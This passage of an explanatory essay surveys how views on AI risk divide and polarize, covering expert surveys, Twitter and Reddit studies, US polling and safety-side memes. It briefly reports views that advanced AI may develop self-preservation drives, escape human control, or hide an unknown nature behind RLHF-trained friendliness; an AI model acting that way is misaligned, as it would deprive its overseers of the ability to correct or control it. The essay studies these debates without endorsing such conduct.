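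Field drew up nine statements from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and asked respondents how strongly they agreed with each on a five-point scale. Field then calculated which answers went together. Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field called this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. Respondents with the opposite perspective, "AI as uncontrollable agent," expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

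Respondents who saw AI as a tool also generally wanted AGI sooner. This is roughly what the two-camp framing predicts, so it counts in the framing's favor.

Beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into two groups, just as height and weight are. When experts were asked whether catastrophic risks were overstated, their average answer was 3.13 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.19. If half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been about 2. Most respondents therefore weren't at opposite extremes, though there could still have been two milder groups.

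Some of the experts surveyed must also have held beliefs from both clusters. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. This position is sensible, since a person can think a danger is real and still think others exaggerate it, but it is very hard to express in an argument between doomers and accelerationists.

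Only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Industry respondents disagreed most strongly, slightly more than safety researchers, but each of these two groups had fewer than 20 people.

Field suspected that some skepticism came from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, or had only heard the name. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The calculation also included safety researchers, who know their own field's terms. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried about AI risk.

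Only about 10% of the people Field contacted for the survey responded, and those who found the subject interesting may have been more likely to respond. Most of the statements were about whether advanced AI would be dangerous and controllable. A questionnaire about open-source models, labor or surveillance might have produced different clusters.

An analysis of Twitter accounts found five. The author of that part of *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, started with about 50 hand-picked accounts and followed their connections to find influential people who posted mainly about AI. An AI model then summarized the views in 400,000 tweets from about 740 accounts, and the author grouped the summaries:

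| Group | Main belief |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic safety establishment | AGI is dangerous, but good institutions and engineering can make it safe |
| High p(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so development should stop |
| Frontier capability maximizers | Scaling up current methods works, and responsible builders should get to AGI first |
| Open-source democratizers | A few closed laboratories are a bigger danger than openly available AI |
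| Paradigm skeptics | Current methods won't lead to AGI, and present harms deserve more attention |

The first two groups both expect AI to pose catastrophic risks, but one wants to keep building and the other wants an international moratorium. The open-source group could agree with e/acc about regulation but worry much more about powerful AI companies than about doomers. A co-author described the project as "fairly low-effort and exploratory," and it excluded anyone with more than 300,000 followers, which left out some of the most prominent people in the debate. The project is still relevant because one would most expect to find only two groups on tech Twitter.

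Guillaume Verdon does not fit neatly into Field's clusters either. Like many people who regard AI as a tool, he wants it developed quickly, but he expects it to be much more than a tool. On that point he is closer to Yudkowsky than to LeCun.

### Decisions that have two sides

Someone could accept that views on AI risk vary widely and still defend the two-camp framing. A government either passes a law or doesn't, and a company either trains its next model or waits. A person who fears extinction and a person who fears unemployment can vote the same way on the most important choice, whether to slow down, even if they agree on nothing else. Politics routinely turns many opinions into two sides, and on this view the labels describe the result.

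Disagreement over slowing down is the most persuasive case for two camps, but slowing down isn't really one choice. Field asked experts when people should build AGI and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon." Where the line between the camps falls depends on the question asked. Someone who chose "soon, but not as fast as possible" would be on the cautious side if the question was whether to go at full speed, and on the accelerationist side if it was whether to stop for a decade.

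The sides also change from one decision to another. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have kept states from regulating AI. The Tech Right had wanted the measure, and its opponents included Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley on the right. It would be odd to call all 99 senators who voted to remove it doomers. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists new to the subject, cites the alliance of Bannon and Warren as an example of how strange AI politics can look from outside.

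Local votes on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, also gave voters a simple choice. In November 2026 they went against the industry on 40 of 41 such measures, according to Gage. But a rural resident who replied to *what is up with e acc* said that opponents of nearby projects talked about losing farmland and would not say they feared an AI apocalypse. Other common reasons for opposition were water and electricity prices. Construction unions want the jobs and resist a moratorium, but a union member who supports a data center does not necessarily support e/acc.

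The two labels would fit best in a decision about the overall pace of AI development. If Congress voted on an indefinite ban on more powerful systems, Yudkowsky and Andreessen would be on opposite sides, and many other people would have to choose between them. Even then, Amodei and other supporters of strict regulation might oppose the ban, and they would side with Yudkowsky again on the next bill on safety testing.

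### Facts, forecasts and values

Where two sides do exist, they could disagree about what AI will do or about what would be good. Evidence can help settle a disagreement about what AI will do, but it is much less useful when people want different futures.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tries to separate these kinds of disagreement in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. It uses AI models to break down the guests' arguments about AI into conclusions and premises, and to fill in premises the guests left unstated. It classifies each premise as a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, or a value judgment. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

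Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the points where the arguments conflicted. Some conflicts depended on others. For instance, two people who disagree about whether AI will improve suddenly may, as a result, also disagree about whether there will be time to fix it. They called a conflict a "root" if settling another one wouldn't make it disappear.

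One pair was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually and defenses to improve along with it, so that a personal AI assistant, for example, could block another AI's attempts to manipulate its owner, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because people would have to keep extremely complex software free of bugs for a century or more while the software changed itself. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether safety measures could keep pace with AI and whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure.

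The wider comparison gave a similar result:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causes and forecasts together accounted for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of the discussion. Values accounted for only about a ninth, and definitions made up the rest. A separate project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months had reached the same conclusion.

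The podcast study also partly supports the binary. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Only 16 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk were neutral. But Koçak and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists, so the comparison could not have revealed a third side. They also found dozens of causal stories within each side. Some optimists thought there was no plausible near-term route to superintelligence, while others thought AI would lack the drives that would make it dangerous.

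The guests on one technology podcast aren't typical of the public, and AI models did most of the classifying. Unstated values are a particular worry because speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments implicit, and the models inferred them by assuming that each argument was meant to be coherent. That probably works when the missing premise is that human extinction would be bad, but the models could infer the wrong value for a speaker who doesn't believe that.

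### Yudkowsky and Verdon

In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky said he could debate Verdon in theory but wasn't sure what they would debate, because they didn't seem to disagree about which actions would lead to which outcomes. Mowshowitz agreed. In his summary, Yudkowsky calls the outcome terrible and Verdon calls it good.

This and the podcast study can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose *p* is the chance of catastrophe if companies build AI quickly, *q* is the chance if they go slowly, *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be, and *G* is the benefit of having advanced AI sooner. A person who weighs harms against benefits should favor speed when *G* is greater than (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

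Most people who favor speed think that the chance of extinction is tiny, so it hardly matters how bad extinction would be. Some think that the chance is high but would be just as high with safety measures, because the measures won't work. These people can agree with Yudkowsky that extinction would be horrible and still reach the opposite conclusion about what to do. On Yudkowsky's reading, Verdon accepts that the chance is high but doesn't count the end of humanity as much of a loss if other intelligent minds carry on, so more evidence about the danger wouldn't change his mind.

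If Mowshowitz's estimate of 15% is even roughly right, most e/acc supporters don't share that view. For them the argument is about causes and forecasts, as Koçak and colleagues found. It can also involve more than one danger. A commenter on *what is up with e acc* described accelerationists who think rogue AI is unlikely but expect their political opponents to gain control of the industry through regulation. They would accept double the risk of rogue AI to halve the risk of political control. If they put those risks at 1% and 40%, for example, they would accept one more percentage point of risk from rogue AI for a 20-point reduction in the risk of political control. That trade is reasonable if the estimates are right and the two outcomes are equally bad, but terrible if they have badly underestimated the risk of rogue AI.

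Values matter to some people who don't want humanity replaced. Another commenter, who was "pro-AI" but didn't identify as e/acc, couldn't rule out a catastrophe yet opposed banning technology on principle, "come what may." A lower or higher estimate of the probability of catastrophe wouldn't change that person's mind either.

Yudkowsky's reading of Verdon may be too simple, however. One defense is that Verdon expects markets to keep people alive. Several readers of Mowshowitz's post also pointed to a line in the 2022 e/acc principles, which says there is no need to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, those without conscious experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. One reader called this a central crux. If the prediction is wrong, the minds that spread to the stars might not experience anything, which would be a disaster by Verdon's own standards. Whether consciousness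 gives an AI an advantage is an empirical question that Verdon and Yudkowsky could have debated.

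## Whether opinion became polarized, and in which sense

Framing AI risk as a fight between two camps might have pushed people apart, even if few fit neatly into either camp. "Polarization" can mean at least four things, and one can happen without the others. Among the US public, worry about AI ending humanity has begun to follow political ideology. No study appears to have measured any of the four over time among accelerationists and doomers on tech Twitter.

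### Four kinds of polarization

Issue polarization means that opinions on a question move toward opposite ends. It would occur, for example, if the experts in Field's survey who gave the two middle answers about when to build AGI switched to "never" and "as fast as possible."

Sorting means that opinions line up with membership of a group, such as a political party. Suppose 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans want AI to slow down, and the numbers then change to 70 and 30. The 200 people are still evenly split, but knowing a person's party now helps predict their opinion.

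Affective polarization is growing dislike and distrust of the other group. Two people could agree that companies should test dangerous models and still come to despise each other because one has "e/acc" in their display name and the other works on AI safety. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of people's political conversations with chatbots, found that hostility and ideological distance were separate. Some people took strong positions without demonizing anyone, and others were hostile despite fairly moderate views.

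Perceived polarization is how far apart people believe the groups are. If Mowshowitz's rough figure of 15% is right, a safety advocate who believed that most e/acc supporters would welcome human extinction would be badly overestimating the distance. An accelerationist who assumed that safety researchers never want anyone to build AGI would make the same mistake, since most of the researchers in Field's survey answered "eventually, but not soon."

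Each kind would leave different evidence on tech Twitter:

| Kind | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Issue polarization | The same accounts' views on the pace of AI drift toward the extremes from year to year |
| Sorting | An account's views on AI become a better predictor of its party or camp |
| Affective polarization | Posts about the other camp become more hostile, or people rate that camp more coldly in repeated surveys |
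| Perceived polarization | Each camp's guesses about the other's views move further from the other's real answers |

Researchers would also need to follow the same people over time. If thousands of angry newcomers join an argument, it will look more polarized even if nobody already there has changed their mind.

### What researchers have measured so far

Evidence over time is also lacking in polarization research on other topics. *When Words Divide* (2026) notes that most computational studies of polarization cover a single moment. Forum members have reported that the tone of the AI debate got worse, but these reports rely on memory, which is less reliable than repeated measurement.

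A few studies of AI arguments on Twitter come close to measuring polarization. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) followed tweets around an open letter on AI and scored how positive or negative they were each day. The scores did not capture a change in the conversation that the researchers had noticed, so the researchers also coded keywords. Neither method shows who disliked whom. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) compared the attention received by accounts on the side of capital and of labor when they discussed AI layoffs. In one comparison of 96 items, it found a threefold difference in favor of capital. This difference in audience attention did not reappear on Reddit, so results from one platform may not hold on another. The five groups in *AI discourse analyzed* came from a single snapshot, so they cannot show whether opinion became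 more polarized over time.

Suitable methods exist. *Political polarisation in turbulent times* (2024) tracked Finnish Twitter from 2015 to 2023 and compared the weekly divisions among people discussing a topic with their political affiliations. On immigration, the two had matched closely since 2018, a pattern consistent with sorting. *Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules* (Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu, 2026) used AI models to record the stance, emotion and agreement in each post, and turned these into a score for affective polarization that works even on a single exchange. Researchers could apply this score to replies between e/acc accounts and safety researchers. Old tweets have become harder to get, but *The Community Archive* (Shehata and Carvalho, 2026) describes a collection of posts donated by X users, without claiming that it represents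 X as a whole.

Koçak and colleagues analyzed arguments from podcasts and found them far more divided on existential risk than on human relationships, where a third of the conclusions were neutral. But they pooled episodes from several years, so their totals can't show whether the division was growing.

By contrast, *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) found notably low polarization over AI on Bluesky, a rival to X, with many users neutral. The researchers collected activity from December 2024 to May 2025 and had an AI model read up to ten posts from each user to judge whether the user was for, against or neutral on a topic. They then checked whether people mostly reposted others in their own group. However, Bluesky's users are unusually alike politically, and few prominent accelerationists would choose to argue there.

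The best evidence over time comes from Reddit. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected posts from 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or fighting about AI, and from four general AI communities. An AI model labeled posts as toxic if they were rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones. In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked opponents of AI, and in anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked supporters.

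The share of toxic posts in the conflict communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then stayed roughly level. The number of posts grew far more, from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. At those rates, toxic posts rose from about 30 a month to about 1,400, mostly because there were more posts and only slightly because a larger share of them were toxic. When OpenAI's new image generator caused an uproar in March 2025, the number of posts rose by 141% but the toxic share hardly changed.

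Many of the communities are about AI-generated art, so it would be a mistake to treat these figures as describing doomers and accelerationists. r/AIDangers, the community whose name most suggests an interest in AI safety, supplied only about 3.5% of the anti-AI posts that Zhang and colleagues analyzed. The researchers also chose communities for their devotion to the conflict, and several of the largest did not exist in 2023. The rise in the first year could therefore reflect new communities as much as worsening tempers in old ones.

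### How a platform can reward hostility

People who blame Twitter for the tone of the debate usually have something like this process in mind:

1. The platform predicts how likely a user is to retweet, reply to or linger over each post, and puts the posts with high predictions near the top.
2. Attacks on an opposing group get more of these responses than other posts do, so more people see them.
3. Writers notice which of their posts do well and write more like that.
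4. Readers who keep seeing the attacks come to like the other group less.

A feed that promotes posts with many replies can raise posts that infuriate people along with posts that delight them, because angry replies count too. This can happen even if nobody involved wants a fight.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied what gets shared, using 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets from US news organizations and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. In each post they counted emotional words and words that referred to the author's own political side or the other one, such as "leftist" or a politician's name. They adjusted for factors such as follower count and whether the post included a picture.

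On average, each extra word about the other side in a post was associated with about 67% more shares. Each negative emotional word was associated with about 14% more, and words about the author's own side made no reliable difference. On Facebook, posts about the other side drew many more "angry" and "haha" reactions, so readers apparently shared them out of outrage or to mock.

The 67% is a correlation, and it covers all mentions of opponents, not just insults. One of the most widely shared liberal posts announced that Trump had been impeached. The pattern can also change in a crisis. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at posts after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and after Joe Biden left the presidential race eight days later. Hostility toward the other side was normally the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity became significantly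 more predictive right after these events. If tech Twitter works the same way, messages of support for Altman may have drawn unusually high engagement in the days after OpenAI's board fired him.

Popular posts might still spread because people choose to follow angry accounts, regardless of the platform. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of Twitter's algorithm from that of users' choices about whom to follow. They recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023, when e/acc was nine months old. For each person, they collected the ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about each tweet.

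Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. People felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's selection, by 0.17 standard deviations, and said they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Most of the effects are small, apart from those on anger, but they show that Twitter was adding hostility beyond what users had chosen by following people.

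*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on whether political posts affect how people feel about opponents beyond the moments just after reading. The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds during the 2024 election campaign. An AI model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three ordinary days, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

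Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group afterward, and people who saw more were 2.5 points colder. American partisans' feelings had typically taken about three years to change by two points. Piccardi and colleagues, who published the study in Science in 2025, did not detect a difference between the parties. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the first group, and the researchers did not measure whether the effect lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

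*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which found no such effect. It randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed how people felt about the two parties. Switching it on did move their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off did not move them back, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through it.

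The two experiments changed different things, so both results could be correct. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the flagged posts from one group's feeds, whereas a chronological feed still contains plenty of hostility if a person follows hostile accounts. Gauthier and colleagues also found an effect on opinions but not on dislike, which is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of polarization.

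The evidence is thinnest on whether writers learn to be hostile. Milli and colleagues mention this as a possibility and say it would make the algorithm's long-term effects larger than the ones they measured. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users can't detect this effect, because if everyone on a platform has learned to write angrier posts, people with a chronological feed will read them too.

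### Do these findings apply to arguments about AI?

These platform studies all concerned Democrats and Republicans, who have long disliked each other, rather than AI. The effect of mentioning opponents seems to depend on how partisan the author and audience are. Rathje and colleagues found that each word about the other side was associated with 99% more shares for members of Congress and 41% more for news organizations. An AI researcher whose followers mostly want to read about AI research might gain much less by attacking doomers.

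Tech Twitter is similar enough in some ways for the findings to be relevant. E/acc supporters put their allegiance next to their names, much as partisans put theirs in their bios. "Doomer" and "decel" are labels like "leftist" or "right-wing," and Rathje and colleagues found a 91% increase in sharing when they looked at general political labels alone. The "haha" reactions fit a movement that spread largely through jokes.

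In the 2024 experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. Rathje and colleagues studied politicians and news organizations, and counted mentions of the other side without measuring how hostile they were, so the two findings don't quite conflict. The experiment suggests that posts may gain engagement by arguing about sides, whether or not they are hostile. In that case, a calm post about what doomers get wrong could do as well as a cruel one, and both might do much better than a post about how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

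Ranking by engagement probably helped some posts about the quarrel spread, since Twitter's algorithm favored angry posts while e/acc was growing. How much of the hostility it caused is unknown. The e/acc founders were already mocking effective altruists when they started out in small audio rooms, where reaching listeners didn't depend on a ranking algorithm.

### Liberals and conservatives in the United States

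The wider public offers much better evidence of change, because pollsters have asked similar questions for years. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the two ideological groups started out close together in 2023 and had separated by 2026:

| | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives concerned | 45% | 44% | −1 point |
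| Gap | Conservatives higher by 3 | Liberals higher by 17 | 20 points |

Liberals accounted for 19 points of the 20-point swing and conservatives for one, a change too small for a poll to distinguish from no change. The 3-point gap in 2023 may not have been real either. If each group had 300 respondents, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so chance could easily produce a 3-point gap but not a 17-point one.

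This is sorting, because concern about AI ending humanity was almost unrelated to ideology in 2023 and is now weakly related to it. In a group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, guessing that every liberal is concerned and every conservative is not would be right 58 or 59 times in 100 in 2026. In 2023, the same guess would have been right slightly less than half the time.

The figures are weaker evidence of issue polarization, because conservatives did not move toward the opposite end. They can't show affective polarization, since a liberal may worry about extinction without disliking anyone who doesn't. A headline about the gap could still increase perceived polarization if readers forget that 44% of conservatives share the worry and 39% of liberals did not say they were concerned.

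The wording of the question matters too. YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI could "cause the end of the human race on Earth." Its 2025 report on the question counted anyone who was "very" or "somewhat" concerned. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the question ambiguous. Respondents might be considering how likely human extinction is, or just saying that it would be bad, so their answers are not a p(doom). However, the ambiguity doesn't easily explain the widening gap unless liberals started reading the question differently and conservatives didn't.

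Polls by party also show a gap, but on different questions. In March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't single out AI, so some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. In a September 18 to 21 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious." Those risks could include unemployment or fraud as well as extinction.

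The party gap was 9 points in March and 24 in September, but the two figures can't be compared because the wording changed. The September figures also count only people who chose "very serious," and two groups can differ a lot in their share of strong answers even when most people in both are worried. Later that month, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac University's pollsters (2026), in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, that they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, a far higher share than YouGov found among either liberals or conservatives.

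### Why liberals moved and conservatives didn't

Four explanations seem plausible, and they make different predictions about conservatives:

| Possible cause | Conservatives should become | Liberals should become |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | More concerned | More concerned |
| Distrust of technology companies | More concerned, unless they trust executives who support Trump | More concerned |
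| Cues from party leaders | Less concerned once Trump favored fast AI development | More concerned, in reaction |
| E/acc framing | Less concerned, especially on tech Twitter | Little changed, or more concerned in reaction |

Because conservatives' concern barely changed, none of these explanations is clearly better than the others. Two opposing causes could also have cancelled out. Suppose progress in AI raised everyone's concern by 10 points. Something else would then have to have raised liberals' concern by another 9 points and lowered conservatives' by 11. In that case, that other influence affected conservatives more than liberals, even though conservatives' overall concern stayed about the same.

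AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, which probably made some people more worried. But liberals and conservatives saw the same progress, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them. They may have experienced it differently. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of very liberal Americans had used AI at some point, compared with 61% of very conservative ones, but only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. Regular use might reassure people, but it is just as likely that people who dislike AI avoid using it, in which case the difference in opinion causes the difference in use.

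Distrust of technology companies could explain the views of liberals, who had a new reason to suspect the industry after several prominent executives welcomed Trump's election in November 2024. It explains conservatives' views less well, because many of them distrust the industry too. In the March survey about technology, YouGov found that vast majorities of both parties were concerned about its effects on misinformation and personal privacy. If such distrust readily led to fear of extinction, more conservatives should have become afraid. Having worked in the industry made little difference. Of people who had ever done so, 43% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

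Cues from party leaders could explain why the groups diverged. On unfamiliar subjects, voters often adopt the views of politicians they trust and oppose the views of politicians they dislike. Biden's order on AI safety in October 2023 and Trump's decision to revoke it in January 2025 gave voters such cues. If these were the main cause, the gap should have opened soon after one of those dates. Figures from only 2023 and 2026 can't show whether it did, though the gap was already present in March 2026, before the White House campaign over AI that September.

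Republican voters have not simply followed Trump on AI policy. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, polled voters in June, September and November 2025 about stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, an idea Trump came to support. It found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" each time. Cues from political leaders may sway voters more on a remote question such as extinction than on whether their own state can protect children.

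They may also affect what people want done about the danger more than whether they believe in it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll from September in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize a lead over countries such as China. A conservative could therefore be as worried as in 2023 but more opposed to a pause, a change that YouGov's question about concern would not measure.

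A change in how people label themselves politically could also have produced part of the gap. If some worried conservatives stopped calling themselves conservative after Trump returned to office, conservatives as a group would look less worried even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show how often this happened. To test whether political leaders influence opinion, researchers could tell a random half of respondents what Trump thinks about AI before asking everyone how concerned they are.

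The e/acc framing is the hardest of the four to connect directly to these polls. Most Americans don't follow arguments between founders and safety researchers on X, and many who oppose AI have probably never heard the word "decel." If the framing had changed minds directly, conservatives on tech Twitter should have become less concerned than other conservatives, but a national poll would include too few of them to detect the difference. The framing could have affected opinion indirectly, through executives and investors who used e/acc language and then gained influence with Trump. But a voter who heard Trump dismiss the danger would be responding to Trump, whether or not the idea had come from Beff Jezos.

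## Memes and mockery from the safety side

E/acc spread largely through jokes, and safety advocates soon responded with counter-memes, which are jokes, images, slogans or labels that answer accelerationist ones. Some are meant to amuse supporters and remind them that other people share their worry. Others are meant to make the accelerationist view look absurd to onlookers, or to reach people who would never read a long post on LessWrong. Few memes do all of this well, because people outside the group often don't understand its in-jokes.

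### The shoggoth

Probably the best-known meme about AI risk began as a reply to a tweet. On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user called @TetraspaceWest posted a crude drawing of two monsters covered in tentacles and eyes. One was labeled "GPT-3," an OpenAI language model. The other was labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wore a small smiley-face mask. The monsters are shoggoths, from a 1936 novella by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. In the story, an alien civilization creates them as slaves, and they bring about its collapse.

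In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. The drawing's point is that this training changes how a model behaves in conversation but may leave something underneath that nobody understands. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) quotes @TetraspaceWest's explanation to The New York Times that a shoggoth thinks in a way people don't understand, and that the comparison did not necessarily mean a language model was evil or sentient.

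A person can accept the comparison and still disagree about the danger. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in January 2023 that people and language models are both "prediction engines fine-tuned with RLHF." On that view, education and social pressure train people much as ratings train a model, so a friendly mask doesn't prove a monster is behind it.

In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci followed the meme through 1,271 posts and 630 images. They found that people used it both to show that they belonged to a community and to teach. They showed they belonged with stickers, mugs and soft toys. For teaching, a user called @anthrupad drew a more elaborate version in February 2023 and labeled each part of the creature with a stage of training. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used that picture to explain the stages in a series of posts that drew nearly 700,000 views. The RLHF Book,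 a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, still includes the picture.

The shoggoth meme never belonged to one camp. *What is the Shoggoth?* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2023), which excerpts the Times article, describes an AI executive who had a shoggoth sticker on his laptop and called it "the most important meme in A.I." The meme wasn't a response to e/acc, and people didn't have to take a side to learn from it how companies train chatbots.

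### "Notkilleveryoneism" and the memes account

Yudkowsky's joking term "AI notkilleveryoneism" had a practical purpose, since he thought "AI safety" had come to cover too much other work. In a March 2023 post, his institute, MIRI (2023), used it as a synonym for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. In *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, published that May, Worley (2023) was glad that people could talk more openly about the danger since the pause letter.

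The term "notkilleveryoneism" makes clear what its users fear, which "AI safety" doesn't. It also makes opposition sound ridiculous, since hardly anyone is in favor of killing everyone, but it gives no reason to think the fear is justified. Some people who worry about AI dislike the term because they think anyone who isn't confident that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone should be careful about saying it would. The term is also inaccurate for people who mostly fear a permanent loss of control that leaves survivors.

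The Twitter account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, usually called AI Safety Memes, still uses the term in its name. Victor Li and others compiled the *AI Safety Memes Wiki* mostly from its posts. The stated reason for the collection is that memes can convey key points "in a sticky and easily sharable form." AI Safety Info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners, hosts the wiki, so readers there can look up the argument behind a joke, while people on Twitter usually see the joke without the explanation.

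### Waluigi

In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, from December 2023, Mowshowitz called e/acc "functionally a Waluigi" to EA's Luigi, a reference to Mario's kindly brother in the Nintendo games and that brother's spiteful double. He thought e/acc's inversion of EA explained many of its positions and much of its hostility.

This insult is also a claim that somebody could check. It fits the name, which the founders chose to troll effective altruists, and the two movements' advice about how fast to build AI, but it fits their philosophies much less well. One reader of the post passed on a friend's objection that many effective altruists also want to maximize well-being without giving humans special status, and that many rationalists would be happy to live on as computer programs. The friend quoted someone who had called the quarrel "transhumanist infighting," a dispute among people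 who all want technology to take minds beyond human limits.

Mowshowitz made the comparison in a post where he complained about "false binaries" and urged e/acc supporters with reasonable views to state them and drop the label. But a Waluigi only makes sense as somebody's opposite, so the joke creates a new binary with EA as the good half. He seems to have noticed part of the problem, since he added that America's two main parties are also Waluigis to each other to some degree. Another reader thought he had misunderstood Verdon's position despite all the time he spent on it, and blamed the tone of the debate.

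### Proud doomers

Liron Shapira calls himself a "doomer." He told a group of people learning to make AI safety videos that he started his show, Doom Debates, in mid-2024. A March 2025 episode is called *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*. In 2026, critics accused Yudkowsky of encouraging violence after an attack on Sam Altman's property. Shapira defended "AI doomers" in *Doom Debates!* and counted himself among them.

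Although the word alone only indicates a side, the show contains plenty of argument. Its stated mission includes raising awareness of extinction risk and building the "social infrastructure for high-quality debate." Shapira also presents the case for doom as a train line, where each stop is an objection that might persuade a passenger to get off. This helps two people find exactly where they disagree.

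Shapira is also willing to taunt people. Nine months before Doom Debates began, he argued with e/acc supporters on X, and the show's notes to a recording of that argument describe it as the only time Beff Jezos was not "too chicken" to debate him. He doesn't apologize for raising alarm either, and said on another podcast that "fearmongering gets a bad rap."

### PLZDONTKILLUS

The most organized attempt to make AI risk funny was "PLZDONTKILLUS," a month-long residency for people who make short videos. Aella, a blogger and sex worker, announced on X in 2026 that applications were open. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* reproduces two of the replies. Andreessen called AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money." Verdon, who had launched his own movement with a joke announcement on Twitter, wrote that "memetic warfare is reaching all time highs" and that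 the project was evil and would cause mass anxiety.

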